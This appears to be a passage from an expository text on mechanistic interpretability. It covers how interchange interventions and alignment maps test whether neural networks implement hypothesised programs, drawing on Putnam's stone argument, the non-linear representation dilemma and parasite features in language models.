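The last case is a variable with a clear role in several tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle, as might be expected from the circular way language models represent the months.

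The evidence comes from copying activations between different kinds of question. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds the result in layer 18, then copied it from the question about August into an ordinary addition. The model then tended to answer 14, and never became more likely to name a month. Across such swaps, it gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Sums such as 3 and 15 would both be March on a circle of twelve months, but here the model kept them apart.

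Copying in the other direction also worked. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into the model's processing of a question about months made it answer "February". For months, weekdays and hours, this copying succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time.

The model could also compute the correct sum but give the wrong answer. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), copying its activations into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The mistake must often have come later, when the model converted the sum into a month. A programmer would find such a bug in the same way, by printing an intermediate variable.

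The model represents the sum on several circles rather than in a single unit. Numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, depending on the circle. On the circle for 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 have the same position, while on the circle for 20, 14 has a different position from 4 and 24. Addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

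This sum plays the same role in four tasks and can take many values, which later layers can turn into a number, a month, a weekday or an hour. It is more like a temporary than a gatherer because the model computes it once for each answer and doesn't update it. It is also harder to set than a variable in a program. To set it by hand using the circles, the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the later layers also use something besides the circles they found.

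## Could such a test succeed for almost any network and any program?

Many of the tests behind these findings use a function called an alignment map, usually a rotation, to re-describe a network's activations before swapping values between inputs. But a sufficiently elaborate map might carry out the program's computation itself, and the test would then succeed whatever the network was doing. Philosophers had already met a similar problem when asking what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

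### A stone that runs a traffic light

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every program of a certain simple kind, one that takes no input and moves through a series of states. Consider a simplified traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Someone could match it with a stone that is warming in the morning sun:

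| Minute | Stone's temperature | Program's state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | green |
| 2 | 20.4 | amber |
| 3 | 20.7 | red |
| 4 | 20.9 | green |

On this mapping, the stone is "green" at 20.0 or 20.9 degrees, "amber" at 20.4 and "red" at 20.7. The mapping works because the stone is never at the same temperature twice, so no temperature has two labels. The transitions are also causal, because a stone at 20.0 degrees in that sunlight had to reach 20.4 a minute later, so its "green" state led to its "amber" state. With other labels, the same four temperatures could represent the stages of a washing machine's cycle.

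For programs with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded that a system implements every program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. John Searle similarly wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude such cases.

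In the 1990s, David Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping covers only what the stone actually did, while the traffic light program also determines what would have happened if the light had been in a different state. For example, if the light had been red in minute 2, it would have been green in minute 3. But if a cloud had kept the stone at 20.1 degrees, the mapping wouldn't have assigned it a program state.

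Chalmers then showed that this requirement is still too weak for programs without input, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it. Suppose the dial has one setting for each state the light could start in. If the light starts red in minute 1, it is green in minute 2, so "dial at red, minute 2" is labeled green. Every combination of dial setting and minute gets a label this way, and the labels are correct for every possible start.

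He therefore also required the object to have a separate physical part for each part of the program's state. In the temperature program, total, count and latest would each need their own part. If each had ten possible values, the object would have to move to the right next state from all 1,000 combinations, including those that never arise in a normal run, such as a count of 0 with a total of 5. Stones and walls are very unlikely to do this.

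Mark Sprevak, who surveyed these arguments in 2018, treats the clock and dial as another argument of the same type as Putnam's. He distinguishes two ways a definition of implementation can be too broad. Under such a definition, too many objects may count as computing, or an object that does compute may count as performing too many computations. Neural networks do compute, so the second problem is the one that applies to them.

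Interchange interventions meet much of Chalmers's requirement because they test what would happen if an internal value were different and give each variable its own part of the network. But these parts are defined after an alignment map re-describes the network's activations, so the strength of the test depends on which maps are allowed.

### Any program for any network that solves the task

Without limits on the map, the problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a network that performs a task passes the test for every program that performs the same task, provided that five assumptions are true:

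- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, even though there is no limit to how many there are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. The paper proves that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if activations are exact real numbers.
- In every layer, there are some activations that would make the network give each possible answer.
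- The network is large enough to give each of the program's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The result closely resembles Putnam's conclusion about programs with inputs and outputs. It covers all swaps of values that come from real inputs, including values that earlier swaps have changed.

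The proof is easiest to follow on a very small network. The earlier network for judging whether two binary digits are both 1 had two hidden units, and its output was h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true". The hidden units simply held the two digits, rotated by 20 degrees. This program gives the same answers in a different way:

```
differ := (x1 ≠ x2)
answer := x1 and not differ
```

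No linear map passes the test for this program. Suppose the base input is (1, 0). The program returns "true" if the value of `differ` comes from (0, 0) or (1, 1), but "false" if it comes from (0, 1). With a linear map, the effect of swapping from (0, 1) equals the sum of the effects of swapping from (0, 0) and (1, 1). To match the program, the swaps from (0, 0) and (1, 1) must each raise the network's output above zero. The swap from (0, 1) then does too, so the network returns "true" where the program returns "false".

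A map without limits can pass as follows:

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Re-describe the hidden activations for each input by writing its number twice, so that (1, 0) becomes the pair 3, 3. Match the first number with `differ` and leave the second unmatched.
2. Swap the first number. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the result is the pair 4, 3, which no input produces. But the pair records what the program would do. Input 4 has `differ` as false, and input 3 has x1 as 1, so the program would answer "true".
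3. Find hidden activations that no input produces and that make the network answer "true", such as h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 5. Let the map translate the pair 4, 3 into these activations.
4. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, using different activations each time.

Every swap now gives the program's answer, although the network never computes whether the digits differ. The map is a lookup table that someone wrote by running the program, and it requires only that the network be able to produce each answer somehow.

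The general proof builds such a table for each layer in turn. A slight change to the activations doesn't alter a clear answer, so each answer has a whole region of activations that produce it. Even with infinitely many inputs, that region always contains an unused point, because the activations that arise from inputs and swaps can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the region has too many points to number this way.

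### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem doesn't apply to networks that fail at the task. Without a swap, the map has no effect on the output, so it can't correct the network's wrong answers. But with a swap, a flexible map can send the mixture of two inputs to a state that gives the output the test requires. A network that does badly on the task could therefore still score well on the test, and Sutter and colleagues found experimentally that this happens.

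In one task, language models had to finish sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The hypothesised program has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other person's name. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. Their map was a neural network that can be run backwards, and they trained it on examples of swaps.

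With this map, models of every size scored 100 per cent on the test while their weights were still random, before they had learned anything about names or English. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training. The program still partly matched them, but less well than before training.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned. A linear map's score followed the model's performance much more closely and came near 100 per cent only at the end. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

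Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a network compares two pairs of objects. As in the original study, rotations could swap the variables for whether each pair matched, but they worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two. The non-linear map was nearly perfect in all three. The original study concluded that the variables were gone by the third layer, but its results show only that no rotation could find them there. However, the most complex map still scored over 80 per cent when the network's weights were random.

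No map worked well for one program, whose variable was the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The network gave 1,280,000 different inputs different activations, so the information had not disappeared. When trained on 1,280,000 swaps, the map could not score above 55 per cent even on those same swaps, but when trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99 per cent on them. The perfect map was probably too complicated for the trained map to reproduce. Maps used in practice have limits even if nobody sets them deliberately, but those limits depend on the map's size and training, not on whether the network uses the variable.

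Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss variables that a network stores in other ways, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. Without that restriction, a high score may be due more to the map than to the network, and there is no agreed way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers faced the same question about probes and never settled it, since a powerful probe can learn a property that the network doesn't use.

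This problem affects claims about meaning as well as claims about computation. If a part of a network represents whatever its matching variable represents, and every program can pass the test, then that part could be taken to represent almost anything.

### How linear maps can mislead

Sutter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the problem does not arise with linear maps. Their theorem doesn't cover linear maps, but these can mislead in another way. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one such "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024).

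Suppose a network receives a temperature x and has to output it unchanged. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output depends on the temperature only through h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect it if it changed, but it is always 0. Suppose the base is 12, the source is 18, and we swap along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 12 on the base and 18 on the source, so the swap adds 3 to each unit. The activations change from (12, 0, 12) to (15, 3, 12), and the output becomes 6 + 12 = 18.

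This is what a variable holding the temperature would do. But the swap didn't change h₃. It read the temperature from a unit that doesn't affect the network's output and wrote it into one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues argued that such a direction doesn't reflect how the network works.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a direction can include something the network ignores and still be the right one. (Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers.) In the example, a change in temperature changes h₁ and h₃ by the same amount, so the natural direction for the temperature weights them equally, even though later steps ignore h₁. Swapping along this direction adds 6 to both h₁ and h₃, and the output is again 18. The misleading swap is different because it changes the output through h₂, which doesn't normally carry the temperature.

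### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can produce a similar effect without the ignored or inactive units that the illusion seems to depend on. The map links two directions that are both in ordinary use. One separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature if the network itself doesn't connect the two directions.

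Their main example is about grammar. An English sentence that begins "The woman next to the counter" continues with "is", just like one about a man. A program that writes "is" after a man and "are" after a woman would be absurd as a description of a competent language model. To see how it could pass the test anyway, suppose a model has two coordinates:

- g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one.
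- n is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" if n is positive.

The model's choice between "is" and "are" doesn't depend on g. We can re-describe the activations with u = g and v = n − g, and match u with the program's variable for gender. "The man" has g = −1 and n = −1, so u is −1 and v is 0. Changing u to 1, its value for "the woman", leaves v at 0. Translating back gives g = 1 and n = v + g = 1, so the model writes "are". Changing gender now changes the verb because v is defined as n − g, so n must change whenever u changes and v stays fixed.

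The paper proves when a linear map can do this. Suppose that g is always at least d away from zero, on opposite sides for the two groups, and varies by at most s within a group. The output is certain once n is beyond t or −t. In normal use, n is never further than M from zero and never closer than m to either of these limits. A map can make n change by k times the change in g. A swap between groups then moves n by at least 2dk, which must exceed M + t to be sure of changing the output. A swap within a group moves n by at most sk, which must be less than m to leave the output alone. A suitable k exists if

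(M + t) / 2d < m / s.

For example, let g stay within 0.05 of −1 or 1, let n always be −1, and let t be 0.2. Then d is 0.95, s is 0.1, M is 1 and m is 0.8. Any k between about 0.63 and 8 works.

Allowing only rotations makes a misleading success less likely but doesn't rule it out. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so in this example it can change n by at most half the change in g. That moves n from −1 to about 0, which isn't enough for the test to succeed. If the groups were further apart, a rotation could succeed too. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem, with stricter conditions, for that case.

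Both proofs assume that the network's normal answers agree with the program. This is true of the addition task below but not of the grammar example, since the model normally writes "is" after "The woman". In the grammar experiments, many words could correctly come next, so the researchers measured how much a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs.

### Finding parasites in language models

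Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates and then swaps one of them. In Pythia 1B, such maps made the gender of the subject control the number of the verb more effectively than rotations alone did. Results were similar in Qwen2 1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations worked about as well as the more flexible map, which may mean that rotations found parasites there too.

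Researchers have proposed the carry in addition as a variable that networks might compute, whereas nobody would seriously propose that program. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, rotations had little success at finding the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model adds two-digit numbers very accurately. The more flexible map seemed to find it in layer 20, where replacing a carry of 1 with 0 usually lowered the answer by 10, as it should.

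Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map for programs in which the carry changes the answer by 1, 2 and so on up to 9. In the program for 3, losing the carry in 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 88, which makes no sense as arithmetic. Every program scored at least 96.6 per cent. The model evidently has a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and other directions that raise or lower its answer, and the map can connect them in any of these ways. So the map's success with 10 is no evidence that Llama uses a carry.

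The finding doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable either, because it may store one in a way that these maps can't find. The definition of a parasite is also somewhat vague, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, and the paper offers signs of independence but no general definition. English grammar settles the question for gender and verb number. For the carry, the case depends on the comparison with absurd programs and on further checks of the network.

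### Several programs for one network

A test can also mislead a researcher who tries only one program when several would pass. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it.

Sometimes this is harmless. A program with a variable for whether the first pair of objects matches is only a less detailed version of one with a variable for each pair. Other programs genuinely disagree. The averaging network with two hidden units computes 2r₁ + r₃ and r₂ − r₁, then adds them and divides by three. It passes every swap for both of these programs:

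| | First variable | Second variable | Values for 12, 15 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 2r₁ + r₃ | r₂ − r₁ | 42 and 3 |
| Program Q | 2r₂ + r₃ | r₁ − r₂ | 48 and −3 |

P's variables are the network's two units. For Q, the map converts the activations to h₁ + 2h₂ and −h₂. If the source is 20, 20 and 20, Q's first variable becomes 60, and the program outputs (60 − 3) / 3 = 19. The matching swap changes the network's activations from (42, 3) to (54, 3), and the network also outputs 19.

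P doubles the first reading and Q doubles the second, but no swap can show that either is wrong. Preferring P because each of its variables has its own unit would need a separate argument, since these units have no activation function that would favour them over other directions. Ruling out all but one program would not be enough either, because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, the only alignment between a program and a network could still be a parasite.

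### Limits, removal and geometry

Restricting the map can make the test harder to pass. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of permitted maps should depend on the explanation's purpose. A common reason for choosing linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, although some needed more than one dimension.

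*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case which maps to allow. Linear maps are reasonable if researchers have independent reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing the same map on an untrained copy of the network also helps. The eight-layer map for the names task would have failed this check because it scored just as well on the untrained network.

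Another check is to remove the part that supposedly holds the variable. Llama 3.1 8B normally gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions right, and it still got 98.8 per cent right after Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions they had found for the carry with their map. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. If Llama depended on those two dimensions for the carry, it should have made many more mistakes on sums that need one. The result isn't conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The check is impossible for gender and verb number, because the model never performs that task.

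The positions of normal inputs give further evidence. Sutter and colleagues moved activations across the plane that each map had found and recorded how the output changed. The model does use the subject's number, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region where it was more likely to produce plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. For gender and for the carry, all the normal inputs lay in a region where the output didn't change. The two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other. Perpendicular directions are only a sign of a parasite, however, since two directions can be unrelated in the network without being exactly perpendicular.

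### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues suggest that questions about which maps to allow are best studied "in connection with generalization and prediction". On this view, it may not matter much if a network implements many programs, because a program explains the network's behaviour only if it helps to predict cases not used to construct the map.

Putnam's mapping fails this test. Someone who knows that the traffic light will be amber in minute 5 can't work out the stone's temperature from that. They have to wait, measure the temperature and then add it to the list for "amber". Similarly, the lookup table for the network with two binary digits only has entries for its four inputs, so it can't be used to predict anything about a fifth.

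Sutter and colleagues' experiment with names provides some evidence for this approach. Their flexible map did well on new sentences with names from its training, but its accuracy was low when the names were new. The map had apparently learned something about particular names, whereas the program's variable, the order of the two people, has the same role whatever they are called.

But parasites can pass this kind of test. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* had Llama 3.1 8B judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and trained a map to make the judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The training sentences were about things like meals and films, and the test sentences used different nouns and adjectives, such as "concert" and "terrible". On these new words, swapping the topic still made the chosen judgement 37 times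 more likely, relative to the other one. This isn't surprising, because the model already distinguishes food from entertainment in general and has a general way to express approval, so the map only had to link the two.

New words are therefore too easy a test, and a harder one is to use the variable in a task that wasn't used to find it. When Feucht and colleagues copied a sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer with that sum, which is difficult to explain if the variable worked in only one task. A real carry variable should also help to explain mistakes. It should hold the wrong value, before anyone intervenes, in at least some of the additions that Llama gets wrong by exactly ten. We have no reason to expect this of a parasite, because the model doesn't use it to add.
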